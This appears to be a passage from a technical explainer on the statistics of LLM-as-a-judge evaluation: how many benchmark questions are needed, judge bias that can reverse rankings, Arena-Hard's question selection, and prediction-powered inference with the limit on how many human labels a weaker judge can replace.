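| Medium | 60% and 80% | 85% | 0.50 | 65% and 75% | 10 points | 160 | 40 |
| Hard | 40% and 60% | 60% | 0.25 | 45% and 50% | 5 points | 765 | 45 |

The last two columns show roughly how many questions each model must answer before the gap equals its 95% margin of error. For observed scores p₁ and p₂ and *n* independent questions per model, the margin is

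1.96 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

With exactly this many questions, an evaluator would still miss the gap about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about twice as many. Fewer are usually enough if both models answer the same questions, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can calculate the number needed in either case.

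With a perfect judge, the hard questions would be almost as efficient as the medium ones. The imperfect judge multiplies the number of questions needed by about 4 for medium questions and 17 for hard ones. Hard questions are therefore much more useful if the evaluator can supply reference answers. If these raised TPR from 60% to 95%, about 120 hard questions would be enough instead of 765.

The medium row also applies only if the judge can handle questions on which the graded models score 60% to 80%. A much weaker judge may find these questions hard, in which case an evaluator without references would do better with slightly easier ones. The right difficulty changes over time, because today's medium questions become easy as models improve.

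### When the error rates differ between models

Adding questions reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for a judge whose error rates differ between models. Suppose two models each answer 80% of the medium questions correctly, and the judge accepts 85% of the correct answers from each. It rejects 65% of the first model's wrong answers but only 45% of the second's, perhaps because the second model makes the same mistakes as the judge. The observed scores are then 75% and 79%.

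This false lead of four points equals its margin of error when each model answers about 850 questions. Increasing the number to 10,000 shrinks the margin to 1.2 points but leaves the lead at four, so the larger test makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

For two models with the same true score *b*, the second model's false lead is

b × (TPR₂ − TPR₁) + (1 − b) × (TNR₁ − TNR₂)

Differences in TNR therefore matter most on hard questions, because models get more of them wrong. The 20-point difference in the example creates a false lead of 12 points if both models are right 40% of the time, but only 1 point if both are right 95% of the time.

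Easy questions are vulnerable to differences in TPR instead. At a true score of 95%, a two-point difference in TPR creates a false lead of 1.9 points, which is more than the observed gap on the easy questions in the table. Such errors can reverse a ranking, and detecting them requires trusted labels for answers from both models.

### What variety adds

Varied questions average out errors that depend on the topic. A judge may be unfair to one model in geometry and to the other in programming. Suppose its errors favour one model by two points on average, but this advantage varies between topics with a standard deviation of six points. With many questions in each of *T* topics, the choice of topics contributes a standard error of 6/√T, which is 2.7 points for five topics and 0.8 points for 50.

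The two-point average advantage remains no matter how many topics the evaluator adds. A judge that gives higher scores for markdown or accepts confident mistakes probably does so in most subjects, so varying the topics does little to remove these biases.

Near-duplicate questions add little information because their results are correlated, which is also why Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites the same correction for groups of similar questions. It divides the total number of questions by the *design effect*, 1 + ρ × (n − 1), where *n* is the average number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If a team writes 100 maths problems and makes five versions of each by changing the numbers, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the 500 questions are worth about 167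 independent ones.

Several answers to the same question also form a group. *GYROval* cites Miller's advice to average the results for each question before calculating a standard error, because treating every answer as independent makes the margin of error too small. With few groups, even the usual statistical corrections understate the uncertainty, and *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the standard minimum. A test with thousands of questions on ten topics therefore gives a poor estimate of how the result would change with other topics.

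The mix of questions also determines what a score means. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) compared model rankings on English prompts overall and on hard prompts alone, using votes from a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Llama-3-8B performed about as well as an early version of GPT-4 overall, but ranked much lower on hard prompts. Because people cast the votes, an AI judge's errors can't explain the change.

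### How Arena-Hard selected its questions

Arena-Hard was an early attempt to select difficult and varied questions automatically. Li, Chiang and colleagues (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024) started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users. They removed duplicates, non-English prompts and multi-turn conversations, then used software to group the rest into about 4,000 topics.

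GPT-4-Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics whose prompts averaged below five. This removed trivial prompts such as "hi" and kept topics such as game development and mathematical proofs. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 random topics. With two prompts per topic, the 500 prompts would provide as much information as 333 independent ones even if ρ were 0.5.

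The seven qualities don't measure difficulty directly, so the researchers also compared pairs of models on 50 prompts at each score. The higher the score, the more clearly the stronger model won. But GPT-4-Turbo both scored the prompts and judged the answers, so this check wasn't fully independent.

To measure *separability*, Li and colleagues counted the pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. Of the 190 pairs among 20 models, Arena-Hard separated 166 (87.4%) and MT-Bench only 43 (22.6%). This comparison overstates the benefit of the selection method, because Arena-Hard also has far more questions and compares each answer with the same baseline model's answer in both orders, whereas MT-Bench scores answers out of ten.

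In a fairer test, the researchers compared 250 prompts chosen by their method with 250 chosen at random, all from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The table also shows the results when a weaker judge graded Arena-Hard. The last column gives the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes.

| Questions | Judge | Separability | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
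| Arena-Hard | GPT-4-Turbo | 87.4% | 0.932 |
| Arena-Hard | Llama-3-70B | 81.6% | 0.705 |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | 22.6% | 0.899 |
| WildChat, 250 selected | GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7% | 0.915 |
| WildChat, 250 random | GPT-4-Turbo | 75.6% | 0.455 |

The random prompts still separated three quarters of the model pairs, but often in an order that disagreed with the human votes. Selecting the prompts affected the order of the models much more than it affected separability, possibly because a vague or trivial prompt gives the judge little to assess except style.

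Llama-3-70B separated almost as many pairs of models as GPT-4-Turbo, but its ranking was much less like the human one. Confidence intervals measure how much a score would change with a different sample of questions, so a judge that makes the same error throughout can still produce narrow intervals. High separability is useful only if the judge also ranks the models correctly. By contrast, MT-Bench's ranking was close to the human one, but its scores were too uncertain to distinguish most pairs.

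Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical subjects. Their benchmark also left out longer conversations and languages other than English, so it was less varied than its 250 topics might suggest.

### How many questions are enough?

The newer Arena-Hard v2.0 has 500 hard questions, about half on coding and half on maths, and 250 creative writing tasks. Like the original, it compares every model with one fixed opponent. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of opponent matters for much the same reason as question difficulty. If the opponent is too strong or too weak, most comparisons end the same way and do little to show how the other models differ.

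Five open judges compared 22 models with one another on all 750 questions, making over 866,000 comparisons in total. A question is *informative* about two models if they get different verdicts against the same opponent. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3, the strongest model, beat every other model on about 500 questions. Only 45% of the comparisons with o3 were informative, compared with 61% for o3-mini, the most informative opponent.

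The next table shows how many questions give an 80% chance of detecting which of two models is better with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Better model's share of informative questions won | Informative questions needed | Total with o3-mini as opponent | Total with o3 as opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

So 750 questions are enough to detect a 60–40 advantage but not a 55–45 one, even with the best opponent. With an average opponent, detecting the smaller advantage takes about 930 questions if the test also uses the size of each win, compared with 1,143 for the simpler test. This many questions can show which model the judge prefers, but not which model is better.

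Choosing a poor opponent reduced agreement with the human ranking as much as choosing a poor judge. When every model was compared with every other, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.33 for the smallest judge, Qwen3 8B, and 0.51 for gpt-oss-120B, a difference of 0.18. These figures are Kendall correlations, which are usually lower than the type used in the Arena-Hard table. Changing the opponent while keeping the same judge shifted the correlation by 0.18 to 0.31. Rankings generally improved as the researchers added questions, but they stayed far less accurate with o3 as the opponent.

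Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend an opponent from the middle of the group being compared, which means a fairly strong one when evaluating leading models. A small trial is enough to choose it, because ten questions answered by at least three models gave a good estimate of which opponents would be most informative.

Even with hundreds of questions, individual verdicts can be unstable. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini three times on Arena-Hard v2.0's hard questions, using the same prompt and the setting meant to remove randomness. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the results changed between runs. Between the first two runs, 56 results moved in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 against it, so the changes almost cancelled out.

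Most of the unstable verdicts came from questions on which the two answers were close. The verdict changed on 43.4% of the questions that the judge had called a tie, but on only about 5% of those with a clear winner. Even a large set of questions will therefore produce many unstable verdicts if models answer them equally well.

A model's rank can also change when its average score is stable. Against the published results of 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs. Its rank changed because several models scored within about two points of it. In an earlier experiment, Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The overall score changed by only 0.18 points, but the result changed on 38.3% of the questions, so an evaluator can't tell from the overall score how often two judges disagree.

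Such checks used to require separate software for each benchmark. *JudgeArena* (2026) runs Arena-Hard, its multilingual version m-Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench with interchangeable judges, so an evaluator can test whether a ranking stays the same when the judge or the questions change.

### Does a good judge stay good on other questions?

A judge's measured accuracy applies to the questions and answers used to measure it. In the invented example, J is 0.60 on easy questions and 0.25 on hard ones. A team that measured J only on easy questions would take a measured gap of 5 points on hard questions to mean a true gap of about 8 points, when the true gap is 20.

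Norman and colleagues report that judges' ranks shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks, but in their table Llama 3.3 70B shifted by 15. These shifts exaggerate the instability because the judges' kappas were close together on MT-Bench. The 21 kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511, so neighbours in the ranking differed by less than 0.01 on average. On JudgeBench, the kappas ranged from 0.271 to 0.875.

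Comparing judges, like comparing graded models, requires questions on which better ones score higher. The kappas of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 were almost identical on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457) but differed widely on JudgeBench (0.309, 0.487 and 0.606). MT-Bench measures agreement with human preferences, and people disagree about many of its answers, which limits how much higher a better judge can score. Norman and colleagues recommend validating a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. The two best judges on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks tested.

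Another problem is that specially trained judges may learn to grade only particular questions or the mistakes of particular models. Singh and colleagues tested this with olympiad-style maths problems. They trained judges on answers from models that solved about 25% of the problems, or from newer or larger models that solved about 45%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model. The judge saw the pair in both orders and had to choose the correct answer both times, so guessing would score about 25%.

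The table shows Mistral-24B's results after training on examples of good and bad verdicts. Even when a test question came from the training set, the answers to it were new.

| Judge's training | Test questions | Weaker models' answers | Stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | From the training set | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| None | New | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Weaker models' answers | From the training set | 76.6% | 72.2% |
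| Weaker models' answers | New | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Stronger models' answers | From the training set | 73.8% | 79.1% |
| Stronger models' answers | New | 66.3% | 69.7% |

The trained judge's accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower on new questions than on familiar ones. The untrained judge did equally well on both sets, so the new questions weren't harder. Training still helped a great deal, but a score on familiar questions overstates how well the judge will grade unfamiliar ones.

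The judge trained on weaker models' answers also lost about three points when it graded stronger models on new questions. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a failure to generalise to newer models. Yet the untrained judge lost almost as much, which suggests that the stronger models' mistakes were harder to catch. Outdated training still reduces accuracy, since training on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy on them from 65.4% to 69.7%.

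A general-purpose judge can also become outdated if the systems it grades change in response to it. Dietz (2026) argues this in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* about search engines and systems that write answers from retrieved documents. Developers increasingly build judges into these systems, for example to rank documents or filter training data. This often brings improvements that people confirm, but it also pushes the systems towards whatever the judge rewards.

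If researchers defined the relevant documents as the top 20 results of one search method, that method would get a perfect score whatever its real quality. Dietz argues that a similar circularity arises when a system uses a judge to optimise its output and the same judge, or a related one, later evaluates it. Validating the judge on older systems that didn't use judges would miss this problem.

Dietz also describes a *knowledge ceiling*. A judge can distinguish systems only by qualities it can detect, so once the best systems satisfy everything it checks, it gives them similar scores even if one is better. This problem is plausible for any judge weaker than the models it grades, but Dietz presents it as a claim to test and reports no new experiments.

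Dietz names four conditions for reliable judging. The judge should be independent of the system it grades, and the task should consist of separate criteria that people can inspect. The evaluation should be based on human-made material, such as lists of required facts, that a language model couldn't guess from the question. People should also recheck the judge in each round of evaluation, using current systems.

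For a team with its own test, this means labelling answers that the models it now wants to compare have given to questions like those it will use. Collot and colleagues also recommend including answers from several models. The team needn't choose all the answers at random. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) used other models' scores to select the answers people should label, and needed 32.5% fewer labels to estimate a judge's agreement with people.

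## How many human labels a weaker judge can replace

A team can use human labels to measure how often a judge errs and to correct its scores. For example, a judge grades 10,000 answers, people label 100 of them, and the team adjusts the judge's average by the errors it finds in the 100. Dorner and colleagues worked out that if the judge is no better at grading than the graded model is at answering, such corrections can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

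### How a judge can reverse a ranking

*Judge bias* is the average score a judge gives a model minus the score that model deserves. If *b* is the true score, then

judge bias = (1 − b) × (1 − TNR) − b × (1 − TPR)

The first term is the share of all answers that the judge wrongly accepts, and the second is the share it wrongly rejects. For example, the hypothetical judge that scored a model at 84% when its true accuracy was 90% has a bias of −6 points, because wrongly accepted answers add three points and wrongly rejected answers subtract nine.

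Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can completely reverse a ranking, which a bias that was the same for every model could not do. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades each model by comparing its answers with the judge's own. The models in the table answer the same 70 correctly, plus some of the other 30.

| Model | True score | Wrong answers it shares with the judge | Score from the judge |
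|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 70 + 20 = 90 |
| B | 90 | 10 | 70 + 10 = 80 |
| Perfect model | 100 | 0 | 70 |

With two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must agree. The judge therefore accepts all of model A's mistakes and rejects every correct answer to a question it got wrong. The effect is weaker with more answer options, but if two wrong answers match only a third of the time, A still wrongly ranks above B, with scores of about 77 and 73.

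Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that a better classifier is right on nearly every question that a weaker one gets right. They also ran a test on MMLU, using GPT-4's answers (84% correct) as the key. They created two imaginary models, 5 and 10 points better than Claude Sonnet, by correcting some of Sonnet's wrong answers. Graded against GPT-4's answers, the three models ranked in reverse order. When Llama 3 70B (79% correct) graded the ten best models on a public leaderboard, the resulting order was wrong but not fully reversed.

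Another judge was right only 60% of the time but kept both rankings almost intact. Its mistakes were random and didn't depend on which model it was grading, so they lowered every score without favouring any model.

### Why the agreement rate doesn't help

In the yes-or-no example, the judge correctly grades 70 of A's answers and 70 of B's. Its agreement rate is the same for both models, but its bias is +10 points for A and −10 for B.

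The bias depends on how a judge's errors divide between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, which the agreement rate doesn't show. A 90% agreement rate therefore guarantees the right order only for models more than 20 points apart. Leading models often differ by two points or less, and guaranteeing their order would require an agreement rate above 99% for each model.

A judge with no bias can still be useless. If a model is right 90% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its answers at random, the average score is correct and the agreement rate is 82%, but the verdicts contain no information about which answers are right. The evaluator also can't know that the bias is zero without labelling answers.

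### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines many cheap verdicts with a few human labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it under that name in 2023. Counting "correct" as 1 and "incorrect" as 0, the basic estimate is

average verdict on the unlabelled answers + average of (human label − verdict) on the labelled answers

Suppose the judge accepts 84% of the unlabelled answers. It accepts 85 of the 100 labelled answers, while people accept 90 of them, so the correction is +5 points and the estimate is 89%.

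The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the formula uses the labelled answers to measure the bias and remove it. This requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the graded model's answers.

Being right on average doesn't make an estimate precise. If the judge errs often, the correction can vary more from sample to sample than a plain average of the human labels would. A tuned version avoids this by giving the verdicts a weight λ:

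average human label + λ × (average verdict on unlabelled answers − average verdict on labelled answers)

With λ = 1 this is the basic estimate, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. For *n* labelled and *N* unlabelled answers, the most precise choice is

λ = covariance of labels and verdicts / [(1 + n/N) × variance of verdicts]

The best weight λ is zero for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, so with the best λ the method is never less precise than the human labels alone. In practice, evaluators must estimate λ from the same few labels, which adds some error.

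Let ρ be the correlation between verdicts and truth. However many verdicts the judge supplies, *n* labels can do the work of at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels. The correlation depends on Youden's J (TPR + TNR − 1), the true score *b* and the share *a* of answers that the judge accepts:

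ρ² = J² × b(1 − b) / [a(1 − a)]

If a model's true score is 0.8 and the judge's TPR and TNR are both 0.8, the judge accepts 68% of the answers and J is 0.6, so ρ² is 0.36 × 0.16 / (0.68 × 0.32), or 0.265. Since 1 / (1 − 0.265) is 1.36, 100 human labels combined with the judge give the same precision as about 136 labels alone. If TPR and TNR are both 0.95, ρ² is 0.732 and 100 labels with the judge are equivalent to about 373 alone. With 100 labels, the 95% margin of error is 7.8 points without a judge, 6.7 with the first judge and 4.1 with the second.

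These figures assume an almost unlimited supply of verdicts. With only 900 unlabelled answers, the 100 labels are worth about 131 and 293.

### The twofold limit

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem is that if the judge's agreement rate is at least 0.5 and no higher than the graded model's true score, ρ² is at most 0.5. Combining human labels with the judge's grades can then match the precision of at most twice as many human labels alone.

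Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge with an agreement rate of 90% makes ten errors, as many as the model. In the best case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones. All 80 accepted answers are then correct, as are half of the 20 rejected ones. The variance that remains once the judge's verdicts are known is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 without the judge. The gain is 0.09/0.05, or 1.8.

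For other true scores b, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 2b, so the gain approaches two only when the graded model is almost perfect. At a true score of 0.8, the ceiling is 1.6. The first judge's agreement rate is also 0.8, and its gain is well below that ceiling. The second judge agrees with the truth 95% of the time, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Weaker judges usually make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects only 17% of wrong ones, the rate Zhou and colleagues measured when Qwen2.5-72B graded a stronger model's maths. If the graded model's true score is 0.8, adding this judge to 100 human labels would give an estimate as precise as about 103 human labels alone. The figure is also 103 in the yes-or-no example, where the judge accepts every wrong answer. Dorner and colleagues prove that the gain cannot exceed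 12.5% in such cases, where the graded model is right on every question the judge gets right.

The theorem depends on how well the judge grades, so it does not necessarily apply to a judge with a low solve rate. A good reference answer may raise such a judge's agreement rate above the graded model's score. But that score rises as models improve, so judges must agree with the truth more often to stay above it.

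### Tests on MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain for several judges. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B graded other models' MMLU answers by comparing them with their own. The gain was below two, and often far below, except when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts on six models were compared with the majority vote of human experts, excluding ties. Some gains came close to two but none reached it, even though GPT-4 was the strongest of the six. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the gain stayed below two even when the strongest model tested graded the weakest.

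These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the measured gains are weak evidence about current judges, though the theorem holds for models of any age. More recent results also suggest modest gains when human preference is the ground truth. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the judgments of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 with people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals on Chatbot Arena. The table gives their estimates, with the value of 100 labels calculated for a true win rate of 50%.

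| Claude Opus 4's rival | Judge | TPR | TNR | 100 labels are worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 74% | 123 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 47% | 102 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 50% | 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 82% | 64% | 128 |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 44% | 102 |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.2 | 64% | 50% | 102 |

Each estimate is based on fewer than 50 votes, so the differences between rows are uncertain. Voters also disagree, which limits how well any judge can predict their votes. Still, the more capable judge wasn't consistently more useful.

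### Ways around the limit

Dorner and colleagues point to tasks that are easier to check than to do, and to tasks with enough data to train a specialised judge. In both cases the judge may make fewer mistakes than the model it grades. If it makes ε times as many mistakes, the ceiling on the gain rises from 2 to 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many could at most quadruple the value of the labels. The judge with a TPR and TNR of 0.95 makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model it grades, so the ceiling is 8, but its actual gain is 3.7.

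The judge can also give its verdict on a scale, such as a probability, instead of yes or no. An answer it considers 55% likely to be correct then counts differently from one at 99%. Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each model's chosen answer on MMLU. The gain rose for every graded model, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge.

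A second theorem explains this result. Even with graded verdicts, PPI can at most double the value of the labels if the judge predicts correctness no better than the model being graded answers the questions. This comparison uses the judge's probabilities after they have been corrected to match how often answers are right. Graded verdicts can therefore bring a weaker judge closer to the limit, but they don't remove it.

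A judge that is weaker overall might be stronger in some subjects, so Dorner and colleagues divided MMLU into its 57 subjects. When GPT-4 graded the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 405B, the gain stayed below two in every subject. When the stronger models graded GPT-4, the gain exceeded two in only six subjects with Claude as the judge and one with Llama.

### Estimators that model the judge's errors

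PPI doesn't need to know why a judge is wrong. An older approach estimates the judge's TPR and TNR from labelled answers and then works backwards from the observed score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

estimated true score = (observed score + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

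With an observed score of 84%, a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, the result is 0.54 / 0.60, or 90%.

The Rogan–Gladen estimate doesn't require the labelled answers to contain the same share of correct ones as the answers being graded. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues held the true score at 50% and varied the share of correct answers in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. PPI became biased, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate didn't. A team can therefore reuse an older set of labels, or collect extra wrong answers to measure TNR, as long as TPR and TNR stay the same.

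The disadvantage is imprecision, because dividing by J magnifies every error when J is small. The method also doesn't use the most direct evidence in a random labelled sample, the share of answers that people marked correct. The table uses the large-sample formulas to show what 100 randomly chosen labels are worth with unlimited verdicts and a true score of 0.8.

| Method | What it assumes | TPR 80%, TNR 80% | TPR 95%, TNR 95% | TPR 95%, TNR 17% |
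|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | Labelled answers are a random sample | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rogan–Gladen | TPR and TNR are the same for labelled and unlabelled answers | 36 | 273 | 3 |
| Basic PPI | Labelled answers are a random sample | 86 | 326 | 84 |
| Tuned PPI | Labelled answers are a random sample | 136 | 373 | 103 |

With the first and third judges, a team using Rogan–Gladen or basic PPI would get a better estimate by ignoring the judge and averaging its human labels. For a judge with equal TPR and TNR, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that Rogan–Gladen can beat the human labels alone only if both rates exceed about 85%. At 90%, it beats them only when the true score is between 17% and 83%, and strong models score outside that range on many tests. None of the seven judges Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close.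 GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

Chen and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, tuned PPI is as precise as two more elaborate methods. The first is maximum likelihood, which finds the true score, TPR and TNR that best fit all the data together. The second replaces each verdict with the average human label for answers that received that verdict. For scores from 1 to 5, the second method can be more precise than tuned PPI, because people may see a bigger difference between 4 and 5 than between 1 and 2.

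In their Chatbot Arena test, these three methods gave 90% confidence intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen. They didn't test how well the human labels would do alone. A standard interval from the same 41 to 49 labels would be at most 26 points wide, so the judges' verdicts seem to have added almost no precision.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method that gains precision by introducing a little bias. It uses maximum likelihood but limits TPR and TNR to ranges derived from the labelled answers. If the judge accepted 76 of 80 correct answers, for example, the method would restrict its TPR to roughly 91% to 97%, a range with a 75% probability of containing the true value.

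The possible benefit is large because much of the uncertainty in a corrected score comes from not knowing the judge's error rates. If a team knew them exactly, *n* labels and *N* further verdicts would be worth

n × (1 + (N/n) × ρ²)

labels, with no ceiling. With 100 labels, 900 further verdicts and the judge whose TPR and TNR are 80%, that is about 338 labels instead of 131. But nobody knows the rates exactly, and a wrong assumption creates a bias that more data won't remove. For strong models, which seldom fail, a wrong TPR does the most damage because it affects nearly every answer.

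Shen and colleagues achieved much smaller gains in practice. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the bounded method reduced the squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best alternatives, as much as adding about 10% more labels would. Fitting separate error rates for the judge's more and less confident answers raised the reduction to about 23% for toxic comments and over 30% for unsafe replies, mainly when labels were scarce.

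In both tests the judge was much larger than the graded model (Llama 3.1 8B grading Qwen2.5-0.5B, and Llama 3.3 70B grading Alpaca-7B), so the results don't show how the method works with a weaker judge. The researchers also used the same labels to set the bounds and to estimate the score, which their theory doesn't cover.

A narrower approach, like the length-controlled win rate, removes the effect of a single bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that this helps only if the human raters used as ground truth don't share the judge's preference. On a set of news summaries, people also rated longer ones higher, and after correcting for length, the method recovered 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

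### Comparing two models

Reusing one model's labels to correct another model's score would halve the number of human labels needed to compare them. This is safe only if the judge has the same TPR and TNR for both models, but strong models' mistakes are harder to catch. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma scored 4.8 points higher on the biology questions. These are the estimates of its lead with Mistral Large as the judge.

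| Method | Labels | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | None | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | One shared set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | A set for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI | A set for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared labels made the error much worse, and its interval did not indicate a problem. Mistral Large's J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so one pair of error rates couldn't fit both models. Tuned PPI put the right model ahead but overstated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

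The study recommends measuring J for each model before sharing labels, along with a confidence interval for the difference. A clear difference is a reason not to share, but sharing can be unsafe even without one. On the maths questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and Gemma led by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

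If both models answer the same questions, an evaluator can apply PPI directly to the difference between their scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that with many more verdicts than labels,

share of labels saved ≈ (correlation between human and judge score differences)²

Because the correlation is squared, a judge that consistently prefers the worse answer can still save labels. The yes-or-no example is an extreme case, since the judge sides with the wrong model on every question where A and B differ, which makes the correlation −1. A few labels on those questions would reveal the pattern, and reversing the judge's verdicts would then give the exact gap between the models. The twofold limit applies to the score of a single model, so it doesn't rule this out.

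Real judges are less consistent. The method also requires people to label both models' answers to the same questions, and it assumes those questions are representative and numerous enough for the usual normal approximation. Gao and colleagues offer a test for small samples, but it assumes the score differences are distributed symmetrically. Dorner and colleagues note that choosing the best weight λ separately for each pair of models can produce contradictory rankings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

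### Choosing which answers people label

The twofold limit assumes that people label a random sample, but the judge's verdicts can also guide which answers they label. Suppose the judge with a TPR and TNR of 80% grades a model whose true score is 0.8. It accepts 68% of the answers, of which 94% are correct, and rejects 32%, of which half are correct. People could then label 68 accepted and 32 rejected answers and weight the two averages by the size of each group. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from 136 randomly chosen labels, the same gain as tuned PPI gives.

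Labelling more of the rejected answers works better because they are the uncertain ones. The best split here divides the labels equally between accepted and rejected answers, which makes 100 labels worth about 156. For the judge with rates of 95%, the best split raises the value of 100 labels from 373 to about 526. For the judge that rejects only 17% of wrong answers, the value rises only from 103 to 104, because most of the mistakes are among the answers it accepts.

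Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such designs on three sets of human preferences and on 19 systems that cite evidence for their answers. They sorted the answers into ten groups by the judge's score and labelled the same proportion of each. This gave most of the available benefit, and adding a PPI-style correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

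Unequal labelling sometimes helped more, but it could increase the error when the judge was confident about answers on which people's verdicts varied. A weaker judge is likely to be confident about a strong model's mistakes, so labelling equal proportions is a safer default. Liu and colleagues also found that a smaller error in each model's score doesn't necessarily make the best model easier to identify.

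Other recent methods adapt the labelling to particular needs:

- Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human and judge ratings a study needs. The method relies on the evaluator having set each answer's chance of receiving a human label, and it assigns more labels to types of answers on which the judge predicts people poorly.
- *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) combines judges with different prices under one budget, relying on cheap ones when money is short. Its proof that this is optimal assumes that the correlations between the judges' scores and the human labels are known, whereas in practice evaluators have to estimate them.
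- *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) provides intervals that stay valid if people stop labelling as soon as the result looks clear. Ordinary intervals assume that the number of labels was fixed in advance.

All these methods need an informative judge. *The RAT* (2026) added GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to 200 human-labelled examples in a test of systems that answer from retrieved documents. The judge accepted so many wrong answers that even a large number of its verdicts couldn't replace a modest number of human labels.

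The methods also treat the human labels as the truth, so who does the labelling can matter as much as which estimator is used. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings. The correlation was 0.55 with a panel of three experts and 0.04 with a panel of five crowdworkers. The judge could replace some of the experts' labelling but almost none of the crowdworkers'.
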